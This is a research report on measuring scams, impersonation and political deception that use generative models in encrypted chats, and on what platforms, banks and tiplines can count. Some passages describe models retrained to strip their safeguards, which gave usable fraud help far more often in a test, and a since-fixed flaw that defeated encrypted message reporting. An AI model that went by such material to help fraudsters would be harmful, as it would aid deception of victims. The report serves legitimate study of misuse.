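# Measuring real-world misuse of generative models in encrypted and private channels

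## What is being measured, and who can see it?

Generative models are AI systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. Most people use them for ordinary purposes, but some use them to deceive others by running scams, impersonating real people or organisations, or spreading political falsehoods. Measuring this misuse means estimating how much of the deception reaches people, what harm it does, and how much of that harm would have happened anyway. Much of the deception travels through private channels, which outsiders cannot inspect, such as encrypted chats, closed groups and phone calls. Nobody can see all of it, so every estimate starts from partial evidence.

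According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, reported incidents are rising, but systematic data on how often AI-enabled crimes happen and how severe they are remain limited. That makes it hard to tell how much AI adds to the overall risk. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) notes that incident reports also rarely name the model that the criminals used.

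Misuse here covers fraud, impersonation and political deception. AI-made sexual imagery is a large problem of its own, and this report discusses it only where the data on it inform measurement methods.

### One scam, four stages

In an invented case, Carol, a 63-year-old widow, gets a message on a dating site from "Mark", an engineer working abroad. Mark does not exist. A man in another country (the operator) made Mark's photographs with an image generator and uses a language model to draft Mark's messages. After two days, Mark suggests moving to WhatsApp because it's more private. They write to each other every morning and night for seven weeks. Then Mark mentions an investment that has done well for him. Carol sends £200, and by the end of the year she has sent £11,000.

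The operator has done four things: made the content, delivered it, won Carol's trust and taken her money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 145 insiders of scam operations, instead describes three phases, called Hook, Line and Sinker. Mai and colleagues use six stages, including planning and evading detection. Four stages are enough for thinking about measurement, because different parties hold the evidence at each.

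| Stage | AI developer | Messaging company | Victim | Bank | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making the content | Requests, if the operator uses its hosted service | Nothing | Only the finished product | Nothing | Little, unless they seize the operator's devices |
| Delivering it | Nothing | Who contacts whom and when; the words too if the chat is unencrypted | Her own messages | Nothing | Her messages, if she reports; basic account data on legal request |
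| Winning trust | Drafts of replies, if the operator uses its hosted service | As above | Everything said to her | Nothing | As above |
| Taking the money | Nothing | Usually nothing | Her own payments | Payments through its accounts | Payments, if someone reports |

Carol sees more than anyone else in the table, but she cannot tell that Mark's face is synthetic or that forty other people are getting the same good-morning message.

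Her bank has the opposite problem. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), examined 60 confirmed romance frauds at six banks and payment firms and reported that firms "typically only have visibility once payments are made" (*Combating romance fraud*, 2025). Fraudsters often began with small requests that looked like normal spending. In 42% of the cases the victim gave the bank a misleading explanation, often under the fraudster's influence. Some victims paid from accounts at several firms, so no single firm saw the full sum. The police usually learn of the fraud last, if at all, because shame keeps many victims from reporting it.

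### What end-to-end encryption hides

On an ordinary messaging service, a message goes to the company's server, which stores it and passes it on, and the company can read it. With end-to-end encryption, the app on the operator's phone scrambles the message before sending it, and only Carol's phone holds the key that unscrambles it, so the company cannot read what it passes on.

WhatsApp has about three billion users and has encrypted personal chats this way by default since 2016. WhatsApp's *About end-to-end encryption* lists messages, photos, videos, voice messages, documents and calls among the things the company cannot see or hear. *Encrypted Messaging and Extreme Speech* (Alphonso, Barbosa and colleagues, 2025) adds that WhatsApp deletes a message from its server after sending it, so the company has no archive to search later, when somebody works out what Mark was. It can act against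 harmful content only through measures that do not depend on what a message contains.

Much stays exposed, though. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *WhatsApp Encryption, a Lawsuit, and a Lot of Noise* that the encryption does not necessarily protect metadata: who talks to whom, when, and each user's network of contacts. A phone may also back up its chats to Apple's or Google's cloud in readable form. Some businesses let WhatsApp's owner, Meta, store and answer their customers' messages, and WhatsApp does not count those chats as end-to-end encrypted. Nor does it count payments made inside the app, because a bank needs the details of a transfer to process it. Encryption also does not protect the copy on Carol's own phone, and a researcher who wants the text of an encrypted chat has to get it from someone who was in it.

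In May 2026 the attorney general of Texas sued Meta, alleging that WhatsApp lacks the encryption it advertises (Ars Technica, *Texas AG sues Meta over claims that WhatsApp doesn't provide end-to-end encryption*, 2026). An earlier class action made a similar claim, and Green found no solid evidence in it. Because WhatsApp's source code is closed, Green could not rule out that the company secretly copies everyone's messages, but thought this would almost certainly leave traces in the app, which outside experts can take apart. The dispute changes little for measurement because neither suit is about researchers reading the chats.

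A private channel is also not necessarily an encrypted one, and which services encrypt messages end to end keeps changing. Telegram does not do so by default, as Alphonso and colleagues point out. Texts between iPhones and Android phones gained end-to-end encryption in May 2026 through the newer texting standard RCS, a change Klosowski (2026) welcomed in *Victory! End-to-End Encrypted RCS Comes to Apple and Android Chats*. Instagram dropped it on 8 May 2026, according to CADE's *Instagram ended support for encrypted chats in May 2026*. TikTok does not offer it either, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted*. The same scam can therefore be readable to the company that carries it on one app but not on another.

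Scammers exploit the difference. Gressel and colleagues found that operators urge promising targets to move to encrypted apps, supposedly for privacy, which takes the conversation away from the first platform's safeguards. The dating site in Carol's case has a record of two days of small talk, but not of the seven weeks that mattered, which took place elsewhere.

### Models that run out of the developer's sight

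Whether an AI developer can see the first stage depends on where the model runs. Requests that the operator types into a hosted chatbot pass through the developer's computers and become part of its telemetry, the data its systems record about how the service is used. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's parameters, so anybody can download them and run the model on their own machine, and the developer gets no record of what they ask.

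The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists two further difficulties: users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards much more easily than a hosted model's, and the developer can never recall the parameters after releasing them. The operator also gives up little quality, since the report puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones. The operator could generate Mark's photographs with Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image 2.1, which accepts up to ten reference images. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) explains that reference images let a generator keep one face consistent across many pictures, and that a model running locally is outside any hosted account moderation.

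There is some evidence that the unseen models are also more helpful. Mai and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute put fixed sequences of questions about romance scams, executive impersonation and identity theft to 14 language models. They graded how usable each answer was from 1 to 6, with 4 meaning material ready for immediate use. Across all models, 5.6% of answers scored 4 or above, compared with 22.5% for "uncensored" models, which had been retrained to remove their safeguards. The study measured the answers models give in a test, not how many criminals use uncensored models. But the result is a reason to doubt that the misuse developers catch on their own services resembles the misuse they can't see.

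If the operator runs an open-weight model and talks to Carol on WhatsApp, no developer has a log of the text and WhatsApp can't read the messages. The first trace that an outside company can connect with fraud may be a payment made weeks later. Even if Carol then gives her phone to the police, they can't reliably tell from Mark's messages that a machine wrote them, because detectors make mistakes. Her case can therefore enter the statistics as a romance fraud with no record that AI was used.

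### Prevalence, incidence and uplift

People who ask "how big is the problem?" may want any of three different numbers.

Prevalence is the share of a defined set of messages, or of people, that has a given property. The figure depends heavily on which set is chosen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that AI-made items account for only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media. That set excludes anything nobody flagged and all private chats, including Carol's. In research on sexual imagery, two figures can be far apart and both be correct. The same report cites one study in which 96% of deepfake videos (AI-made imitations of real people) were pornographic, and a ten-country survey in which 2.2% of respondents said someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. The first figure is a share of videos and the second is a share of people,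 so neither can be converted into the other.

Incidence is the number of new cases of a harm in a given period. The FCA puts reported UK romance-fraud losses at over £106 million for the financial year 2024/25 and cites a police estimate of £11,222 lost per victim. If both figures describe the same cases, there were roughly 9,400 reported victims. The true number is higher, and the total doesn't show how many of the 9,400 were deceived by a persona written by AI.

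Uplift is the difference between the harm done with AI and the harm the same actors would have done without it:

uplift = harm with AI − harm in the counterfactual

The counterfactual is what would have happened if AI had not been available. Suppose Carol's operator had already run the same scam for years with stolen photographs and a phrasebook, and would have taken the same £11,000 without AI. Then the uplift in her case is zero, even though AI wrote every word. If he speaks no English and would never have tried the scam without AI, all £11,000 is uplift. The messages on Carol's phone would look the same in both cases.

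Analysts cannot observe the counterfactual, so they have to construct one, and their choices differ. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a baseline of attackers who make negligible or no use of AI. Debates over releasing a single open-weight model often focus instead on "marginal risk", the harm the release adds given the other models and tools already available. With that second baseline, each successive release can look nearly harmless while total harm grows, a difficulty that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges.

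### Breaking harm into factors

Harm becomes easier to reason about as a product:

harm = attempts × people reached per attempt × success rate × average loss

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) use a similar formula for cyberattacks. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. AI can raise the total through "volume uplift", which means more attacks, "efficacy uplift", which means each attack is more likely to work, and "target uplift", which means access to richer or better-defended victims. Because the factors multiply, a 20% rise in all four slightly more than doubles the harm.

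In an example with invented numbers, a scam network makes 100 attempts a year, and each reaches 1,000 people. One person in 1,000 pays, losing £10,000 on average. The network could then start using AI in either of two ways. In the first, a chatbot does the writing in 90 of the 100 attempts, and the better prose raises their success rate from 0.10% to 0.11%. In the second, the network uses AI in only two attempts, for live video calls with a convincing fake face. Those two attempts succeed with 1% of the people reached, who lose £50,000 on average.

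| | No AI | AI in 90 attempts | AI in 2 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | 100 | 109 | 118 |
| Total loss | £1,000,000 | £1,090,000 | £1,980,000 |
| Loss in attempts that used AI | £0 | £990,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Uplift | – | £90,000 | £980,000 |

Adding up the losses in every case involving AI would give almost the same total for both networks, even though the uplift differs nearly elevenfold. Harm rose by 9% in the network where 90% of the content was AI-made, and nearly doubled in the one where only 2% was. Counting victims would also mislead, because most of the damage in the second network came from the size of the losses.

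The first pattern is not unusual. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that in political manipulation, distributing content often costs more than producing it. Free text may therefore remove a constraint that hardly limited anyone. The formula also has to change for political deception. Its last two factors become the share of people persuaded and how much their change of mind matters, neither of which banks record.

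Even for fraud, the evidence on the factors is uneven. A developer can count suspicious requests on its own service, which gives some evidence about attempts. A messaging company can count how many strangers an account writes to. Banks know the losses that pass through them. All of these counts are open to selection bias, because the cases observed may differ systematically from those missed. The operators whom developers catch may be more careless than the rest, and the victims who come forward may be less ashamed. Incident reports have the same weakness. They can establish that an episode happened, but Wu and colleagues warn that they do not measure how often such episodes occur.

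The success rate is the hardest factor to measure because it requires counting the people who did not pay. The FCA reviewed only cases in which a victim lost money, with losses from £100 to £428,249. Someone who ignored Mark's first message has no loss to report and made no unusual payment for a bank to query. The messaging company carried that message, but could count it as a failed scam only if it knew the message was part of a scam.

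## What can platforms measure when they cannot read the messages?

A messaging company that cannot read a user's messages can still see when the account was registered, with which phone number and on what device. It can also count the messages the account sends, see where they go, and see how many recipients reply to or block the sender. In a 2019 white paper on bulk messaging, WhatsApp described looking for abuse at three points: at registration, while an account is sending messages, and when other users report or block it. One of its examples was an account that tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds, five minutes after registering. Nobody types that fast, so the company can ban the account without knowing what the messages were about.

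Mark's account would look much less odd:

| What the service records | Typical sign of abuse | Mark's account |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Many accounts on one device | Perhaps two or three on one phone |
| Message volume | Hundreds of messages within minutes | Some forty good-morning messages a day |
| Contact pattern | Writes to strangers who don't reply | Writes to people who gave him their number and reply daily |
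| Reports and blocks | Unrelated people complain within hours | None until a target grows suspicious |

Signals like these are better for detecting mass mailings than courtships, but they can be powerful against large networks. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes two networks on Facebook that could be detected without reading private messages. One had more than 500,000 accounts and Pages, supposedly spread over many countries, but a small number of devices ran a disproportionate share of them. The other had about 575,000 dormant accounts with almost no posts. A script had apparently generated their Hindi names, in combinations that a native speaker would be very unlikely to use.

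WhatsApp also counts forwards, and labels a message as forwarded many times once it is at least five forwards away from its original sender. The counter is inside the encrypted message, so the phone can read it but the server can't. Some totals presumably still reach the company, because it announced a 70% fall in the number of these messages soon after limiting them to one chat at a time in April 2020. That number includes prayers and recipes as well as false claims, and the counter restarts at zero when someone copies and pastes a text instead of forwarding it.

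Services partly choose how much data they record. Signal, an encrypted messenger, has answered American subpoenas with little more than the dates an account was created and last connected. Comparing abuse statistics across services could therefore make the most private service appear to have the least abuse.

### How a user report opens a message

A platform can read an encrypted message if someone in the chat shares it. When a user reports a WhatsApp chat, the app sends WhatsApp up to five of the reported contact's latest messages in readable form. On Messenger, if a chat with a new contact shows signs of a common scam, the app asks whether the user wants to share recent messages for an AI review, even if no one has reported the chat, according to Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026).

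A company that never saw the original has an obvious problem here, because the person reporting could have made the messages up. Facebook's answer, which it introduced for Messenger's encrypted chats in 2016, is called message franking. It relies on a keyed fingerprint, a short code computed from a message and a secret key. Without the key, the code reveals nothing about the message, and nobody can feasibly find a different message and key that produce the same code. The procedure has five steps:

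1. Mark's app picks a fresh random key *k* and computes a fingerprint *t* of his message *m* with it.
2. The app encrypts *m* and *k* together, and sends *t* alongside, outside the encryption.
3. The server can't read *m*, but it computes a second fingerprint, *s*, from *t*, the names of sender and recipient and the time, using a key that only the company holds. It passes everything on to Carol and need not keep a copy.
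4. Carol's app decrypts *m* and *k* and recomputes *t*. If the result doesn't match, the app rejects the message, so Mark can't send her anything that she would be unable to report.
5. If she reports the message, her app sends *m*, *k*, *t* and *s* to the company, which recomputes both fingerprints. A match proves that Mark's account sent exactly these words to Carol at that time.

*Fast Message Franking* (Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues, 2018) described a way to defeat Facebook's reporting scheme. The researchers built an encrypted attachment that opened as an abusive picture on the recipient's phone but as a harmless one in the report. This worked because Facebook's encryption let one file open under two different keys. Facebook changed the system after the researchers disclosed the flaw.

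For measurement, franking does little more than rule out forged evidence. It doesn't establish that Mark's words are false or that a machine wrote them. Only the company has the key behind *s*, so only the company can run the check, and outside researchers have to trust its totals.

The larger weakness of user reports is that people report only what they recognise as abuse. In the network of 500,000 accounts, Meta found that users often took the AI-made bait posts for ordinary junk and so might never report them. Donors to fake animal-rescue charities expected nothing in return, and many never learned they had been cheated. If AI makes deception more convincing, reports could fall while the harm rises.

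### What a ban count counts

WhatsApp banned over 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025, according to Meta's *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (2025). Meta's newer total, 10.9 million scam-centre accounts in all of 2025, covers Facebook and Instagram, so the earlier figure is still the one to cite for WhatsApp.

It is tempting to read 6.8 million as a measure of how much fraud WhatsApp carries. But Meta says it caught accounts before the scam centres could put them to use, and an account closed on its first day may have had no victims at all. The harm comes from the accounts that survive. In an invented example, scammers open 10 million accounts and the company finds 60% of them, so it bans 6 million and misses 4 million. There are two quite different ways for the ban count to reach 9 million:

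| | Accounts opened | Share found | Bans | Accounts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 million | 60% | 6 million | 4 million |
| Better detection | 10 million | 90% | 9 million | 1 million |
| More scammers | 15 million | 60% | 9 million | 6 million |

The published figure would be the same in the last two rows, even though one has six times as many scam accounts still active as the other. A banned scammer who registers again also adds to the count, so a high total can be a sign that bans don't work very well.

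WhatsApp's ban counts are hard to interpret because they depend on how well the company detects and blocks abuse, as well as on how much abuse there is. In 2019 WhatsApp said it banned about two million accounts a month for bulk and automated messaging. It now bans tens of millions of accounts a month, according to Meta's *Our Policies Against Scams and Fraud* (2026), which also says that the company can't always know what a fake account would have been used for. In India, where the law requires monthly figures, bans have recently fallen by 44%, from over 9.8 million in June 2025, as NDTV reported, to 5,470,958 in April 2026, according to Republic World's *WhatsApp’s Crackdown Intensifies* (2026). Abuse may have fallen, but scammers may equally have become harder to detect, or WhatsApp may have blocked more of them at registration. The Indian figures also cover any breach of Indian law or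 WhatsApp's terms, so fraud accounts for only some of the bans.

Outsiders can also affect how many accounts a platform closes. In November 2026 Meta closed 176,000 WhatsApp accounts because Pakistan's telecoms regulator asked it to, according to Dunya News' *Meta shuts down 176,000 WhatsApp accounts on PTA's request* (2026). The accounts used deactivated or recycled phone numbers.

Companies often publish a "proactive rate" next to the count, and it is easy to misread. Meta removed 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Scam ads that neither Meta nor any user noticed are missing from both figures, so the rate could be 92% whether Meta finds most scam ads or hardly any. A rising rate can also mislead. In the Indian data, the share of bans that came before any user complaint rose from about 20% to about 25% between the two months above, while the number of such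 bans fell by roughly a third.

A fall in user complaints is also an unreliable sign that misuse has fallen. User reports about the most frequently impersonated celebrities dropped by over 80% after Meta improved its detection. Meta says the scammers then switched to posing as doctors, soldiers and financial advisers, whom a victim cannot easily look up.

### What happened when Messenger went dark

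Counts from before and after a company encrypts its messages would help show how much it can no longer see. No such counts exist for fraud, but they do for child sexual abuse material, because US law requires online companies to report what they find to a single clearing house, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's CyberTipline has taken these reports from companies and the public since 1998, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Meta began making end-to-end encryption the default in Messenger in December 2023.

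The next year, reports fell from 36.2 million to 20.5 million. The campaign group Fight the New Drug cites this drop along with NCMEC's warning that it does not mean less harm. Part of the drop came from a change in how companies report. They had begun to "bundle" reports, so thousands of people sharing one viral video could produce a single report. When NCMEC unbundled the 2024 data and counted incidents instead, the total was 29.2 million, according to the NZ Herald.

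| | 2023 | 2024 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports as filed | 36.2 million | 20.5 million | 15.7 million |
| Incidents after unbundling | 36.2 million | 29.2 million | 7.0 million |

Bundling accounts for 8.7 million of the 15.7 million, a little over half. Meta's services account for 6.9 million of the remaining 7 million, according to IBTimes UK. NCMEC told a US Senate committee that Facebook's encryption was the "likeliest factor".

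The evidence for that is good, though circumstantial. If offending had fallen everywhere, other companies' reports should have fallen too, but their combined total hardly changed. The timing also fits. The totals can't rule out that some offenders left Meta for services that report little, or that Meta changed its detection in other ways during the same months. Nobody can convert the 6.9 million missing incidents into a number of children, because the same material can be reported many times. Meta said in 2021 that copies of six videos had made up more than half of the child-exploitation content it reported over a two-month period. Reports have stayed near the lower level since the drop. *The Work Never Stops* (NCMEC, 2026) gives 21.3 million for 2025, though that figure again counts reports, not incidents.

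An earlier episode in Europe is in some ways the cleaner experiment. In December 2020 a change in EU privacy law removed the legal basis on which companies had voluntarily scanned messages for abuse images. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* reports that reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58% until a temporary exemption restored that legal basis. The rule change cannot plausibly have reduced abuse itself by that much. The exemption expired on 3 April 2026, so any reading of European figures for 2026 has to allow for the same effect.

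Both episodes involve images that companies had already identified. Software compared files with a list of these images and generated reports without a user having to suspect anything. Fraud has no comparable list, and no single place to which every company must report it, so if encryption hid a similar share of scams, the drop in detection might not appear in any statistic.

### Two figures from open platforms

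A company that can read the posts on its service can properly estimate prevalence by drawing a random sample of what people see, having reviewers label it, and calculating the share that breaks a rule. Even then, the estimate depends on how reviewers label the sample. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram at 0.09–0.11%, up from 0.06–0.07%, and attributed the apparent rise of about half to better reviewer training and changed review procedures.

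Neither of the two best-known figures for AI-made political and other misinformation comes from a random sample. In December 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that AI content about elections, politics and social topics had made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms during that year's major election periods, including those in the United States, India, Indonesia and the European Union. The denominator therefore included only items that Meta's partner fact-checkers had examined and rated as misinformation. It covered misinformation on any subject, while the numerator was limited to AI items about politics or social topics. The figure is now historical, because Meta announced in January 2025 that it was ending its fact-checking programme in the United States.

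The other figure, 7.33%, is several times higher. It comes from *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025), which classed 6,024 of 82,076 misleading posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025 as AI-generated. The study found the posts through Community Notes, where volunteers attach explanations to misleading posts. It used only notes that had become visible to everyone, which happens only if raters with differing viewpoints find a note helpful. A language model processed only the text of the notes and marked a post as AI-generated if at least one of its notes mentioned AI.

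Why 7% on X and under 1% at Meta? The platforms, the fact-checkers and the periods all differ, but part of the gap is arithmetic. In the X data, 38.78% of the AI posts were about politics, as were 46.94% of the others. From these shares one can work out three different answers from the same 82,076 posts:

| Fraction | Result |
|---|---|
| AI posts on any topic ÷ all misleading posts | 7.3% |
| AI posts on politics ÷ misleading posts on politics | 6.1% |
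| AI posts on politics ÷ all misleading posts | 2.8% |

The last row is closest to how Meta calculated its fraction, although Meta also counted social topics. The choice of fraction accounts for more than half of the apparent difference between the two companies.

The X study can miss convincing AI fakes, because a volunteer who doesn't notice that a picture is synthetic will write a note that never mentions AI, and the post then counts as ordinary misinformation. This could explain why the language model rated 76.83% of the AI posts as hardly believable, compared with 61.50% of the rest. AI fakes may be cruder, but the same gap could appear even if many were excellent. To check the labels, three people looked at 100 pairs of posts and picked the one in each pair more likely to be AI-made. This is a sensible test of whether posts labelled as AI-made are more likely to be so than the others,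 but it doesn't give the rate of false alarms, which matters when only 7% of posts are labelled as AI-made. If the model had wrongly flagged just 2% of the posts that weren't AI-made, those errors would make up about a quarter of the 6,024 posts it flagged.

Either percentage would be a poor guess for private chats. The posts on X drew more than 168 billion views in total, around two million each, and a post has to reach somebody who is willing to write a note. Only one person sees Mark's messages. Fact-checkers also examine public claims, not personal messages such as "I can't wait to meet you". The AI posts on X were mostly pictures and video, with only 12.63% containing neither, but a romance scammer needs a handful of photographs and thousands of lines of text. The true share in private chats might be higher or lower than 7%, and there is no way to tell which from the X data.

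### Counting without reading

Cryptographers have proposed ways for a service to learn totals about encrypted messages without learning who received what. These methods fall into three families, and each handles some kinds of deception better than others.

A threshold tally counts complaints about a message and keeps the message secret until the count passes a threshold. Liu, Roche and colleagues (2022) designed such a system, called FACTS. The server keeps a large table of cells, all initially off. A message's fingerprint determines a set of cells scattered across the table, and each complaint switches on one of them. Many messages share each cell, so the server can't determine which message a complaint was about. But a phone that holds the message can identify its cells and use them to estimate how many people have complained. Once the estimate passes the threshold, the phone discloses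 the message to the service for review.

This would work well for a fake recording of a politician that passes unchanged through ten thousand family groups. It would miss Mark's messages to Carol, because each exists in only one copy. Generative models make such misses more common, because a scammer can have a model reword the same lure for every target. Each version then has its own fingerprint and is counted only once.

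Private matching compares what is on the phone with a list of known items. It uses fingerprints that change little when someone crops or shrinks a picture, and the protocol hides the list from the phone and the non-matching pictures from the company. Kulshrestha and Mayer (2021) built a prototype for encrypted messaging. That same year, Apple announced a plan to check photos being uploaded to its cloud storage against known child-abuse images, with human review only after an account had about thirty matches. Apple dropped the plan after more than a year of protest.

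The main objection is that the same system can match any material placed on the list. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson and other prominent security researchers argued that a government could order a company to add political material, and that users would have no way of finding out. Kulshrestha and Mayer came to share this worry about their own design and publicly called the technology dangerous. An attacker can also get an innocent person flagged by crafting a harmless-looking picture that matches an entry on the list.

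Defenders reply that safeguards can limit this. Apple promised to use only entries supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions, and a company can publish a fingerprint of the whole list so that anyone can check that every phone has the same one. A stronger reply, for measurement, is that the system could report only totals and never identify anybody. That removes the danger of false accusation, but not the objection that a phone is inspecting its owner's private messages on someone else's behalf, and a later government could demand names with the totals. How much weight this deserves depends on how far one trusts future legislators, which is not a question cryptography can settle. Matching also counts only material that is already known, so it would miss a newly generated face.

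Noisy aggregate counts protect people by making each individual answer unreliable. The idea goes back to a survey technique that the statistician Stanley Warner published in 1965. Suppose every phone answers one question: did a stranger ask this user to move money into an investment this month? With probability 3/4 the phone sends the true answer, and with probability 1/4 it sends the opposite. If Carol's phone sends "yes", nobody can be sure that it is true. But if *p* is the real share of users with a "yes", then

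share of "yes" answers received = 0.75*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*) = 0.25 + 0.5*p*

If 26% of the answers are "yes", *p* is 2%. With a million phones, the margin of error is quite good, at about 0.17 percentage points either way. With a thousand phones, it is more than 5 points, which makes the estimate useless. Even the large sample is too small to measure rare harms. If one user in 100,000 is in the middle of a scam like Carol's, a million phones would include about ten such users, but the margin of error is about 1,700 users.

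Prio (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) is a variant that needs less noise. Each phone splits its answer into random-looking pieces and sends them to separate organisations. Each organisation adds up the pieces it receives, and combining these sums reveals the overall total. Individual answers stay private as long as at least one organisation refuses to pool its raw data with the others.

The noise is easier to correct for than the mistakes of the classifier on the phone, because the size of the noise is known. The classifier has to decide whether a message was a stranger's investment pitch. If it wrongly flags 1% of users, it adds about a percentage point to the estimate no matter how many phones take part. Critics will also reasonably object that a classifier installed to count scams could later count something else. Asking for volunteers meets much of that objection, but volunteers are unlikely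 to be typical, and a woman who is hiding a romance from her children may be especially unlikely to sign up.

### What researchers can demand

The law can sometimes compel companies to share data they don't publish. The strongest such rule is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can ask for data that is already public on the platform, such as posts and their view counts. A national regulator can also approve them as "vetted researchers" and require the company to give them internal data for a study of systemic risks in the EU. The detailed rules for vetted access took effect on 29 October 2025. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data safe.

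Private messaging falls outside these duties because the Act defines an online platform as a service that spreads information to the public. In January 2026 the European Commission added WhatsApp to the list of very large platforms, but only because of Channels, its public broadcast feature. Even if the Act covered private chats, a company could ask the regulator to amend a request for data it does not have, such as the text of encrypted messages.

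Researchers could still use Article 40 to study how people get into private chats. Facebook and Instagram are on the list, and Meta describes scams that recruit there with ads or posts before moving their targets elsewhere. Vetted researchers could ask for data on how many users saw ads that Meta later removed as scams, and how many tapped through. Those figures would cover the "people reached" factor for one route into fraud. However, researchers have struggled to get even public data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access.

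The messages that companies can read also change over time. When Instagram dropped encrypted chats in May 2026, Meta regained the ability to read messages there. Encryption on Instagram had been optional, so the effect may be small, but a rise in detected scams after that date could reflect Meta's greater access to messages rather than more scams. Texts between iPhones and Android phones began to be encrypted that same month, and as that encryption spreads, mobile networks lose the ability to filter those texts by their wording. Comparing 2025 with 2026 therefore requires knowing which messages the company could read on each service in each year.

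## What do tiplines show about AI-made deception on WhatsApp?

Encryption doesn't stop people in a chat from showing its messages to others, and tiplines make that easy. A tipline is an account, usually a WhatsApp number run by a fact-checking organisation, to which people forward suspicious messages for checking. The organisation replies to the sender and gets a copy of a message it would otherwise never have seen.

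WhatsApp publishes little about how much material users send to tiplines. The EU's code on disinformation suggests that messaging services report, where possible, how many claims users send to fact-checkers. WhatsApp's *Report September 2025* (2025) lists 13 fact-checking organisations in the EU that use its products, but doesn't say how many claims they receive. Better figures come from the organisations that run tiplines and from researchers who work with them.

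### From a forwarded message to a verdict

*Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2022) reports that Checkpoint, a tipline run by the media organisation PROTO during India's 2019 general election, received 157,995 messages in four months. Nearly half were exact copies of other submissions, and many of the rest differed only slightly, so the first step is to group the matching and similar messages.

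For pictures, the software compares fingerprints, as in private matching. The researchers treated two pictures as the same if their fingerprints differed in fewer than 31 places, which sorted 34,655 different images into 23,597 groups. For text, a language model turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so the same claim in Hindi and English produces similar lists. The software finds the earlier message most similar to each new one and puts the new message in the same group if their similarity is at least 0.9 out of 1.

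A journalist then looked at three messages from each of the 559 text groups that had at least five different wordings. In 98% of the groups, all three made the same claim. This check can reveal messages that the software wrongly grouped together, but not messages it wrongly kept apart, which are the bigger worry when a model has reworded a claim.

Next, someone has to decide whether there is anything to check. Only 257 of the 559 groups contained a claim that a fact-checker could test. Many of the others were spam or questions about when the tipline would reply. If the organisation has already checked a claim, the tipline can return the verdict at once. This happens often. Garimella told the news site Context that 40% of the viral content people forward has already been fact-checked many times. A new claim goes to a human checker, who looks for evidence and replies later.

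### How much of WhatsApp reaches a tipline

Kazemi and colleagues compared Checkpoint's messages with those from more than 5,000 public WhatsApp groups about Indian politics over the same four months. Anyone can join these groups through an openly shared link, so researchers can join and save what members post.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Of images shared over 100 times in the groups, how many also reached the tipline? | 67% |
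| Of text messages shared over 100 times, how many did? | 23% |
| Of images found in both places, how many reached the tipline first? | About 50% |
| Of the most-shared tenth of images, how many did? | About 80% |

A figure of 67% is impressive for a service that depends on strangers volunteering. Published fact-checks did much worse, matching only 12 of 119 popular texts. The lower figure for text may partly reflect the matching method, which scored 0.73 in an earlier test, where 1 means finding every true match and no false ones.

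The timing result is the most useful one for studying private channels. If an image reached the tipline before it appeared in any of 5,000 public groups, someone had already received it elsewhere, quite possibly in a family chat.

The comparison is limited because it used public groups as a substitute for private ones. Political parties set up thousands of such public groups to promote their agendas, so what circulates there may not resemble what people send their relatives. Only 25% of the image clusters on the tipline matched anything in the public groups. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the unmatched images are a sign that tiplines also capture what people share in private. That is plausible, but some of the images could have come from public groups outside the sample or from other apps. Nobody can calculate from these data what share of popular private images reached the tipline. Doing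 so would require a sample of private messages, which researchers can get only if users donate them.

The study also predates the wide use of generative models. Checkpoint's three most-submitted images were an old government circular taken out of context, a false claim about flags at a rally and doctored screenshots of a television programme. The study supports using tiplines to find viral rumours, but it can't show whether people forward AI-made fakes as readily.

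### What people send in

*WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (Shahi and Hale, 2025) covers a later set of tiplines. Six fact-checking organisations each ran one during elections in four states and one union territory. The researchers analysed 580 text messages in English, Hindi or Telugu that 451 users had sent and fact-checkers had handled. The fact-checkers took an average of 2.92 days to publish an answer.

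| Checkers' rating | Messages |
|---|---|
| False | 105 |
| Partially false | 33 |
| True | 58 |
| Other (mostly out of scope, inconclusive or too little information) | 384 |

False and partially false messages make up 24% of everything in the table, but 70% of the messages that got a clear rating. A tipline could truthfully publish either figure as its "share of misinformation". Any share of AI-made items also depends on whether undecided items are counted in the total, and this will matter most when checkers leave many items undecided.

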